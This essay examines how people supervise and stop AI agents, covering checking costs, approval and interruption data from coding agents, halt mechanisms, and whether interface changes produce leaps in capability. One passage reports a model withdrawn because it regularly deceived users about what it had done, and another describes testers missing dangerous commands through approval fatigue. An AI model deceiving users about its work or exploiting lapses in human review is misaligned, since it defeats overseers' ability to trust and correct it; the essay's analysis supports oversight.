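People who direct an AI also have to judge its work and sometimes stop it. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated whether people would keep enough control to do this once software acted on their behalf. Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, wanted people to keep operating software themselves. Maes thought they would have to hand much of the work to agents. The two agreed on more than the title suggests, and their points of agreement have held up well.

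### The debate of 1997

Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He argued that if people can see what a system is doing and predict what their actions will produce, they feel in control and are willing to take responsibility for the result. One of his team's displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a treatment plan. The team took odd lines on the display for a bug, but the lines turned out to be groups whom the police had brought in on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice.

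Maes replied that computers no longer held only what their owner had put there, that most new users had no training, and that the number of tasks kept growing. She said people with too much to do eventually have to delegate, and that they would delegate to software too. One of her group's agents had two months to sell its owner's second-hand CD, starting at $12 and never going below $9. She didn't mind giving up control over the details, just as she didn't mind not knowing how a mechanic fixed her car. But she worked only on tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

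Her main prediction has held up well, at least among programmers. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more of them were declining to join a study of how much AI speeds them up, because they did not want to work without AI. METR gave this as its main reason for considering the results unreliable. Their refusal shows that they want to delegate, not that they have to, but the difference may not matter much in practice.

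Shneiderman and Maes were both wrong about language, and neither foresaw that people would delegate by writing ordinary sentences. Shneiderman considered natural-language interaction a failure because the products that had offered it were gone, and he expected speech to remain a niche tool. Most agents of the time didn't use natural language, and Maes agreed that speech was ambiguous and carried little information.

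Shneiderman's warnings about supervision look much better. He pointed out that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system in an emergency if they can't predict what it will do, even when it could help. He also complained that a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervising agents as a topic. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand and overrule an agent, and said agents would still need a good visual interface alongside them.

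Others have since built on this common ground. Eric Horvitz combined automation with direct manipulation in Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings. Xie and Xie have an agent build small applications for each task, so that the person again works with the agent through visible controls.

People have not kept to Maes's rule about low-stakes mistakes, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some agents retrieving patients' medical records and others trading cryptocurrency, though some of these may have been tests. When mistakes can do serious harm, somebody has to check for them.

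### Why checking takes longer than asking

A 200-word instruction takes 75 seconds to speak. Suppose an agent works on it for four hours and produces a 10,000-word market report with 40 important factual claims. Reading the report takes 42 minutes at the average speed of 238 words a minute. If looking up the source of a claim takes three minutes, checking all 40 takes another two hours. The review takes 2 hours and 42 minutes in total, about 130 times as long as giving the instruction.

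A faster agent doesn't shorten the review. If it finished in one hour instead of four, the whole job would take 3 hours and 43 minutes, and review would make up 73 percent of that. A person running five such agents at once would have 13 and a half hours of review to do.

Checking a random sample of the 40 claims saves time but can miss every error. Checking 10 claims takes half an hour, and if four of the 40 are wrong, the sample has a 30 percent chance of including none of those four. Checking 20 claims reduces that chance to 5 percent but takes an hour.

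Some tasks take more work to review than others. A person can check a room booking by glancing at the confirmation, however long the agent spent finding the room. For programmers, Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift towards evidence that the agent produces, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps to reproduce a result. This can save a lot of reading. But an agent that misunderstood the request may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding, so someone still has to decide whether the tests cover the right things.

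Checking already seems to hold back software development. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, which became clear when she produced one enormous set of changes. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million automated workflows, which show a lot of activity on new features but flat or declining progress in the main version of the software. O'Reilly blames design reviews, compliance and product decisions as well as testing, so reading code is only part of the delay.

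Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate how badly more AI work substitutes for human work in this process. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where anything below 1 means that each kind of work is worth little without the other. In the standard formula for this, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

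If AI effort and human work both start at 1 and AI effort rises tenfold, output rises by only 26 percent, and even unlimited AI effort would hardly add to that. The equal weights are assumed for this example, and the human work includes much more than checking. The estimate also reflects how companies work now, and they could reorganise. But it helps explain the results of Demirer and colleagues, who found moderately more new apps in four large app stores but no increase in total use.

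### Checking during the work

If reading a finished result is so slow, involving the person earlier might help. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested this idea in April with PISTA, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. An agent's work is hard to check in a spreadsheet because its decisions lie in the formulas, while the grid shows the resulting numbers.

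Eight people first tried a simpler version of PISTA, which paused after every step and let them correct it. Five hesitated to change anything because they couldn't tell how the change would affect later steps. When an edit affects later steps, PISTA therefore keeps the original and redoes those steps on a separate branch, so the person can compare the two. It pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, it can show the formula instead of highlighting every cell, so the person has only one thing to check.

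In the main study, 16 people each did two financial tasks, one with PISTA and one with the same agent without these features, which made all its changes at once and then gave a summary. Each task had five requirements, and an expert had judged that people could finish it within 15 minutes.

| Average result | PISTA | Stripped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
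| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good, and the paper reports no significance test for the number of problems found. So people understood the agent's work better and could correct it with shorter instructions, but there is no clear evidence that they got better results.

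Twelve of the 16 also felt more ownership of the spreadsheet. Sabouri and colleagues count the participants' growing trust in PISTA as a benefit. But one participant said that trusting it more meant not needing to check as thoroughly. If the work is no more accurate, checking less could be a step backwards.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. That conclusion is stronger than a study of 16 mostly young, experienced users on short tasks can support. Someone who had to follow an agent step by step for four hours would also save little of their own time, and would probably stop paying attention well before the end.

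### How often people approve and interrupt

Coding agents provide the best data on what people do in practice. Anthropic's Claude Code originally needed the user's approval to run a command or change a file, unless the user had turned this off. Anthropic found that the share of sessions in which people let it act without approval roughly doubled with experience, to over 40 percent among those who had used it for 750 sessions.

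Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble instead.

That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. In 32 percent of cases people wanted to add technical context or correct something, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

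People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for developers, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These requests made up for some of the reduced supervision, but they help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

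Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to carry out an action. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't alarming by itself. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

To measure how often people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands when they appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053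 commands, or 89 percent.

The testers refused only six of the commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, still less than 90 percent.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it ran this test while preparing to replace permission requests with the automated check. It made that check the default for many subscribers in August 2026. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and programmers might well be more careful with a real project. The decline over a session is harder to explain away, because long sessions are when people most need something else to check the work.

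People seem to be much better at judging plans than commands. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans are easier to read than commands, there are fewer of them, and the user knows better than any automated check what they wanted. It would make sense to have people review plans and software check most commands, as long as the software is good. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

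Companies that build AI still involve people in most of their own coding. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Human developers at Google review the code that AI generates, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

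The 88 percent figure measures involvement, which can be very light, since someone can steer a change by typing one sentence of guidance without reading the code. AI may still contribute a lot, because it can speed up research while people choose the direction of most changes. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in an interview published in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

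### Ways to stop an agent

An order to stop can be a single word, so it is as easy to give as any other. The hard part is making sure it works and comes in time.

One approach is to train models to accept being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules will protect people only if training reliably makes models follow them.

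OpenAI has built a central system outside the model that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Stopping a model this way should depend much less on its cooperation. But a company can cut off only the models that run on computers it controls. Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it elsewhere, and no central system can stop that copy.

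In the 35 seconds a halt takes, an agent that acts every five seconds would take seven more actions, and a thousand such agents would take 7,000. But in most cases, much more time passes before anyone gives the order to stop. Someone who checks an agent every half hour will notice a problem 15 minutes after it starts, on average. Cutting the halt from 35 seconds to one would barely shorten the total delay, so better monitoring would help more.

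Stopping also doesn't undo what has already happened. If the agent organising the retirement party has invited 20 of the 40 guests for the wrong evening, stopping it leaves 20 people with the wrong date and 20 with no invitation. Nielsen notes that undoing an action gets harder once the system has sent an email or booked a ticket. He wants an agent to agree on a cost limit and firm boundaries before a long task, and afterwards to provide a receipt listing what it changed, what it assumed and what the user can still undo.

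Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, although it used a model to classify them and couldn't see everything that happened afterwards. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. It could stop and ask before each of these, and people would probably read four requests far more carefully than 500.

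### A brain signal for stopping or consenting

For most people, a stop signal from the brain would replace pressing a key, which is already quick. It could matter much more to someone who can't move or speak and is directing a robot arm or an agent. A slow channel would hardly be a problem, because choosing between stopping and continuing takes only one bit.

The decoder would have to recognise the signal reliably, and everyday decoding still gets some words wrong. A fixed phrase is easier to recognise, and the password that Kunz and colleagues used to unlock their inner-speech decoder worked more than 98 percent of the time. A phrase that people are unlikely to think by accident works well for giving consent, which is seldom urgent. It is less suitable for stopping a robot arm as it swings towards a glass, because the person watching needs a short signal that comes to mind at once, and such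 a signal is easier to trigger by accident.

Even rare errors add up when a decoder runs continuously. Suppose it checks once a second whether the person wants to stop, and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks. In a four-hour task it makes 14,400 checks, so it would stop the agent about 14 times for no reason. If each false stop takes two minutes to sort out, the person loses almost half an hour. Requiring two detections in a row would reduce this to about one false stop in 70 such tasks, but would delay each intended stop by a second. This also assumes the errors are independent, and a stray thought about stopping could easily last longer than a second.

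The harm from a false stop depends on what the machine is doing. An agent writing a report can usually resume its work, but a robotic exoskeleton that freezes halfway up a step could make its wearer fall.

False consent is usually worse, since the agent may then send a message or spend money. If someone refuses five requests a day and the decoder reads one refusal in 50 as approval, the agent will do something they refused about once every ten days. Asking for a second confirmation would reduce this to about once every 500 days, if the errors were independent. So it makes sense to let a weak signal stop an agent, but to require a deliberate, repeated signal before the agent does anything that can't be undone.

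A decoder could also look for reactions, such as surprise or annoyance, that the person has not decided to act on. These might give the agent a useful reason to pause and ask. The absence of such a reaction shouldn't count as consent, because failing to object is different from agreeing.

Implants that detect alarm in the brain would also do little about the failures in Anthropic's test, in which nearly nine in ten testers approved the dangerous command. If they approved it because they hadn't really read it, their brains would have shown no alarm.

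## Whether a change of interaction alone has produced a leap

A better interface can only bring out ability that a machine already has. The Oxford study of patients and chatbots suggests that much of this ability can go unused, because the models did far better alone than people did with their help. A way of interacting that closed most of that gap would help people a great deal, even if the models themselves did not improve.

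It is hard to find a case where a change of interaction alone has produced a leap, because new interfaces usually arrive with better models, lower prices and a lot of publicity.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would take an old and a new model, and an old and a new way of directing them, and have people do the same tasks with all four combinations. Suppose they completed these shares of the tasks (the numbers are invented):

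| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 85% |

The new interface adds 10 points with the old model and 25 with the new one. Of the total gain of 45 points, 10 come from the interface alone, 20 from the model alone, and 15 only from having both. Supporters of either could claim those 15 points, so the interface's contribution has no single value. But the claim that a change of interaction alone produced a leap has to rest on the top row, where the model stays the same.

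Few studies have data from real people for even the top row. Laban and colleagues came close by comparing GPT-4o when it was given the same facts all at once and one at a time, but they used simulated users. The best-known case with real people is the launch of ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and the models behind it

Since GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI had let developers connect its language models to their own software through an API (application programming interface). In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. ChatGPT followed in November. According to OpenAI (2022), it came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

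Before ChatGPT was released, developers could already type a request in English and get a useful answer. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman said the models' raw abilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, didn't differ substantially.

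OpenAI did add some training. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. The trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained the model to produce replies like those they preferred. It had used the same method for InstructGPT, with slightly different data.

OpenAI's announcement illustrates the effect with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT gave a cheerful account of his visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then imagined what he would have thought of the country. Heaven quotes Schulman as saying that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users can get what they want by going back and forth. Still, OpenAI admitted that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking.

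ChatGPT therefore changed several things at once. It had the dialogue training and a chat window, and OpenAI offered it free to the public instead of to programmers. Strictly speaking, the dialogue training was a change to the model. But it hardly affected benchmark scores and its only purpose was to make the model easier to talk to, so it seems fair to count it as a change in interaction. The price was not a change in interaction, and the same chatbot at $20 a month might have attracted only a small fraction of the users, though nobody can test that now.

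Developers had been typing plain-language instructions to models for years before ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT was a leap, it came from conversation and easy access.

The response surprised the people who made ChatGPT. Leike told Heaven that he and his colleagues didn't understand what was driving it. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report in which Greg Brockman, a co-founder, says of the staff, "None of us were that enamored by it." OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, and revived it only when those failed to catch on internally.

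This fits poorly with the argument that somebody will quickly exploit any unused ability because there is money in it. The people who knew the models best didn't expect much from a chat window. Altman has said that he expected an outside developer to build something like ChatGPT on the API, and that OpenAI encouraged developers to try but they wouldn't quite do it. OpenAI's own rules may have been part of the reason, because they prohibited many kinds of chatbot for a long time.

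But the ability was recent. When the chat window came out, the GPT-3.5 models were less than a year old, and even GPT-3 was only about two and a half years old. The chat window could not have made ten years' worth of progress in language models available, because most of that progress hadn't happened yet.

### A jump in use and a jump in what people get done

Nobody disputes that use jumped, but early estimates vary. The best known is 100 million monthly users after two months. Willison has more trust in a figure of over 30 million, which came from people who knew OpenAI's data, because the higher estimate relied partly on browser extension data.

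Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) gives 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026, a twelvefold rise in about three years. Throughout that time, people could still use ChatGPT by typing into a box, while the models behind it improved greatly. The chat window may explain much of the early growth, but the later growth probably came more from better models and word of mouth.

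Total output depends on how many people use a system, how often they use it and how much each use achieves. ChatGPT multiplied the number of users. If ten million people who had never used a language model each ask for a birthday poem, use jumps, but the hardest task anyone can hand over stays the same.

Better models moved that limit much more. METR measures it with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. By METR's original estimates, GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had one of 5 minutes. ChatGPT's paying users got GPT-4 in the same chat window, and the tasks they could hand over became about eight times as long. The launch of ChatGPT had changed the interface but made little difference to benchmark scores.

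For someone who couldn't program, the real leap was going from having no access to a language model to having one that could draft a letter. It is harder to say whether this was a discontinuity, because there is no earlier series of measurements of what ordinary people could get language models to do. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points, because without them there is no trend to break.

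The number of ChatGPT's weekly users can't settle the question either. It had to start from zero, and AI Impacts leaves out such measures.

### One model in different harnesses

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran many tests that hold the model fixed and change the harness, the software around it. These are the most plentiful measurements resembling the top row of the table, but they match it only partly, because the written request is usually the same in every harness and nobody steers the model during the test. They measure how much the harness adds to the model's work, not how much easier it makes that work to direct.

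The most careful of these tests, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), ran seven models in three coding harnesses. It also repeated runs with nothing changed, because an agent often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on the next. On 45 hard programming tasks, a repeat run typically changed 13 percent of the outcomes. Switching harness also changed 13 percent, and switching model changed 26 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 tasks in every run, whichever harness it used, while the weakest model never solved more than 15.

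There were exceptions. One harness, OpenCode, scored 8 or 9 points lower than the others with one model, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other harnesses. So a harness can matter a lot for a particular model, but no harness was better in general.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 8 models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in a common harness and in one from its own maker. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harnesses. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, did not give models longer time horizons than METR's own general-purpose harnesses. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code did better than METR's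 harnesses in 50.7 percent of cases and Codex did better in 14.5 percent.

METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, checking on the agent as it works, whereas its tests had no human input. A harness that makes an agent easier to supervise could therefore be an improvement without scoring any better on those tests.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. It tested ten models on everyday office and software tasks in seven harnesses. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points. Stronger models' scores tended to vary less between harnesses.

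Some studies find that the harness matters as much as the model, or more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on a coding benchmark, where the same model typically varied by 15.6 points across harnesses and the same harness by 12.0 points across models. In *DeltaScience* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, a better harness added 11.0 points, about twice as much as switching models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used questions that require web searches and other tools, found a 28-point difference between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, Anthropic's more capable models depended more on the harness, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

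| Study and what it compares | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, tasks with a changed outcome | 13% | 26% |
| Shi and colleagues, range of effects | 8.7 points | 45.1 points |
| Yao and colleagues, range of scores | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for one | about 11 to 15 points in the five leading harnesses |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged*, median range | 15.6 points | 12.0 points |
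| *DeltaScience*, gain from one switch | 11.0 points | 5.1 to 6.0 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses a study compares. Shi and colleagues included models from the cheapest to the best, so the models differed a great deal. *DeltaScience* switched between a model and its smaller version, or between two fairly similar models, so the difference between models was small. The public results come from teams that submitted at different times, and even repeat entries with the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points.

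Chance also explains some of the apparent effect of the harness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in each of two harnesses, but the two runs disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best harness in the study for each task would have solved all 39. This is weak evidence of hidden ability, because picking the best of several identical runs after seeing the results would also produce a high score, and Liu and Han found no sign that any harness reliably does better on particular tasks.

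The largest gains from changing an interface tend to come from fixing a broken one. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. A bad interface can hide most of what a model can do. Once the connection works, improving it further adds much less, and the next large gain has to come from the model.

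We can also express the harness effect as years of progress. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent on a set of coding tasks, depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The best score rose by 24 points in about a year and a half, so the older model's 20-point spread equals a little over a year of progress, and the newer models' spread equals about three months. These estimates are crude, but both are far less than ten years.

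Harnesses seem to affect cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40 across harnesses, while the same model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points. A cheaper harness could still help many people, because it lets a company offer an agent to those who couldn't afford one before.

### Personal agents

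The newest candidates for a leap are personal agents that work in the background. OpenAI introduced one, Dots, in September 2026, shortly after Meta began promoting another, Muse. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that improved efficiency made this possible.

The main novelty is that a Dot can act without a request. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), it might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the owner approves. In every earlier way of directing a computer, the person had to think of the task first. A Dot can propose a goal for the person to accept or reject. That is a bigger change in the interaction than replacing a keyboard with a microphone or an implant,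 and it could help when people don't know what to ask for.

The journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot for a short time and was impressed. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy. It also helped fill in an insurance form by finding his lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents.

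A chatbot with access to the same email and files could presumably have done most of this if he had asked. Researchers could test whether the change of interaction matters by giving one group a Dot and another group the same model in an ordinary chat window, with access to the same accounts, then counting the errands each group completed in a month and the time they spent on them. Nobody has published such a test, so for now there are only demonstrations.

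The limited evidence suggests that when such a product becomes possible depends on the underlying model. Dots launched with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had just abandoned that model's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Such deception would be a nuisance in a chatbot, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that works unsupervised.

Muse is free, and Meta plans to take a share of the purchases people make through it. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. This may be another jump in use, but setting up an account takes a minute, and Meta promoted Muse heavily. We can learn very little from the number of accounts about what those people have got done with Muse.

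Personal agents were also anticipated. In 2023 Bill Gates expected this kind of assistant within five years, and something close to it was on sale within three, which was somewhat early but not ten years early. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to let people direct several of these agents, called Dots, at once. The time it takes to check their work will limit how much that helps.

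### The speed of brain implants

There is enough data on brain implants to apply AI Impacts' method directly. The record speed for producing text with an implant was about 8 words a minute in 2017, set by someone steering a cursor to letters on a screen. It rose to 18 in 2021, with someone attempting to write by hand, and to 78 in 2023, with someone attempting to speak.

The method compares each new record with the trend up to the previous one. Speed rose by 10 words a minute in the four years to 2021, or 2.5 a year if the trend is a straight line. The next record added 60 words a minute, which would have taken 24 years at that rate. It took two years, so it came 22 years early.

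If the trend is exponential, speed was growing by a constant percentage instead. Going from 8 to 18 in four years means growth of about 22.5 percent a year. The discontinuity is then

ln(78/18) / ln(1.225) − 2 ≈ 5.2 years.

So the same three records give a moderate discontinuity if the earlier trend was linear and none if it was exponential. Two earlier points are the minimum the method needs, but they aren't enough to tell whether the trend is a line or a curve. AI Impacts leans towards an exponential trend when the shape is unclear, which puts the 2023 result below the ten-year threshold. Even on the linear trend the jump wouldn't be robust, because it's not very surprising for a third point to miss a line drawn through two others.

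The choice of trend has mattered just as much in other cases. AI Impacts found that the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that bends upwards more steeply.

The inputs also need some care. Both of the leading systems of 2023 got about a quarter of their words wrong, and the faster one had a much smaller vocabulary. Counting only correct words makes both results less impressive:

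| 2023 result | Years early, exponential trend | Years early, linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| 78 words a minute | 5.2 | 22.0 |
| 58.5 correct words a minute (same system) | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| 62 words a minute, large vocabulary | 4.1 | 15.6 |
| 47.2 correct words a minute (same system) | 2.8 | 9.7 |

Counting only correct words with the large vocabulary, the result narrowly misses the threshold even on the linear trend. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* describes the advance from cursor to handwriting as threefold, whereas a rise from 8 to 18 words a minute is 2.25-fold. If the threefold figure is right and the earlier record was about 6 words a minute, the 78-word result comes 18 years early on the linear trend but 3.3 years early on the exponential one, so whether it meets the threshold still depends on the choice of trend.

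Much of this gain came from the change in interaction. The three records differ most in what the person tries to do. Steering a cursor and handwriting both produce one letter at a time, but speech produces whole words, and people have practised it all their lives. Better decoders and electrodes also contributed, so the change in interaction doesn't explain the whole gain, but it contributed more to this measure than to any other in this comparison.

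There isn't much room left for a leap of this kind. The review's forecast is that speeds will level off at about 160 words a minute, the speed of natural conversation. A jump from 78 to 160 would equal only three and a half years of progress on the exponential trend. The top speed of speech implants has barely changed since 2023.

### The number of people who can direct software

The best case for a discontinuity caused by interaction may be the number of people who can get a computer to do something that no designer prepared for. Before language models, these were mostly programmers. Suppose there were 30 million of them in 2022 and their number had been growing by 5 percent a year.

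If all of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users in 2023 count as additions, the total rose from 30 million to 130 million in one year. At 5 percent growth a year, that increase would have taken 30 years, so it came 29 years early. If only one user in ten counts, the total rose to 40 million, which is less than 5 years early. About 21 million users would have to count for the increase to come ten years early.

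It is unclear who should count. Someone who got ChatGPT to rewrite a complaint to their landlord did get a computer to do a task that no button or menu was built to do. But in 2023 few people without training could have used ChatGPT to build a working program, which is the skill the original 30 million had.

The starting point is just as doubtful. Writing a spreadsheet formula also tells a computer to do something new, and far more people can do that than can program. If there were 300 million such people and their number was also growing by 5 percent a year, adding all of ChatGPT's users would again bring less than five years of progress.

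So a jump of more than ten years is plausible if the starting group is defined narrowly and the newcomers generously. Much of it would be due to the interaction in the broad sense, since developers had had access to similar models for almost a year and the changes were the dialogue, the chat window and the price. A supporter of the plain-language view could fairly cite this jump, but it is a jump in how many people can direct a computer at all, and it doesn't show how much each of them can get done.

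### The length of the task that one instruction starts

METR's time horizon is a good measure of how much a single instruction can achieve, because in METR's tests the model gets a task and then works alone. A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI runs for two hours, and it may well finish much sooner, according to AI Engineer's account of a METR talk.

On the newer version of the test, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 14 and a half hours in February 2026, more than 200 times as long. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. It also depends on the required success rate, and falls to about an hour if the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time.

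Almost none of this gain comes from a new way of giving instructions, since every model received its task in writing. The harness was necessary because a model without tools can't do a day's programming, however well it understands the request. But in its comparison, METR found that once models had a decent harness, a more elaborate one made no clear difference.

The rise in AI time horizons isn't a discontinuity either. A report on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes as an improvement in line with the trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. A new interface that doubled the length of task people could hand over would equal less than four months of progress at the faster rate, or less than eight at the slower one.

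People probably leave some of this ability unused, because they often give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Suppose they hand over tasks only a tenth as long as they could. An interface that made it easy to trust and check an agent might close that gap at once. This would be very valuable, and at the current rate the tenfold gain would equal one year of progress.

A ten-year jump would require a far larger gap. Even at the older, slower rate, task length would have to grow about 59,000-fold in one step. Starting from 2 hours and 42 minutes, the AI would have to complete, from one instruction, a task that takes a skilled person about 80 years of full-time work.
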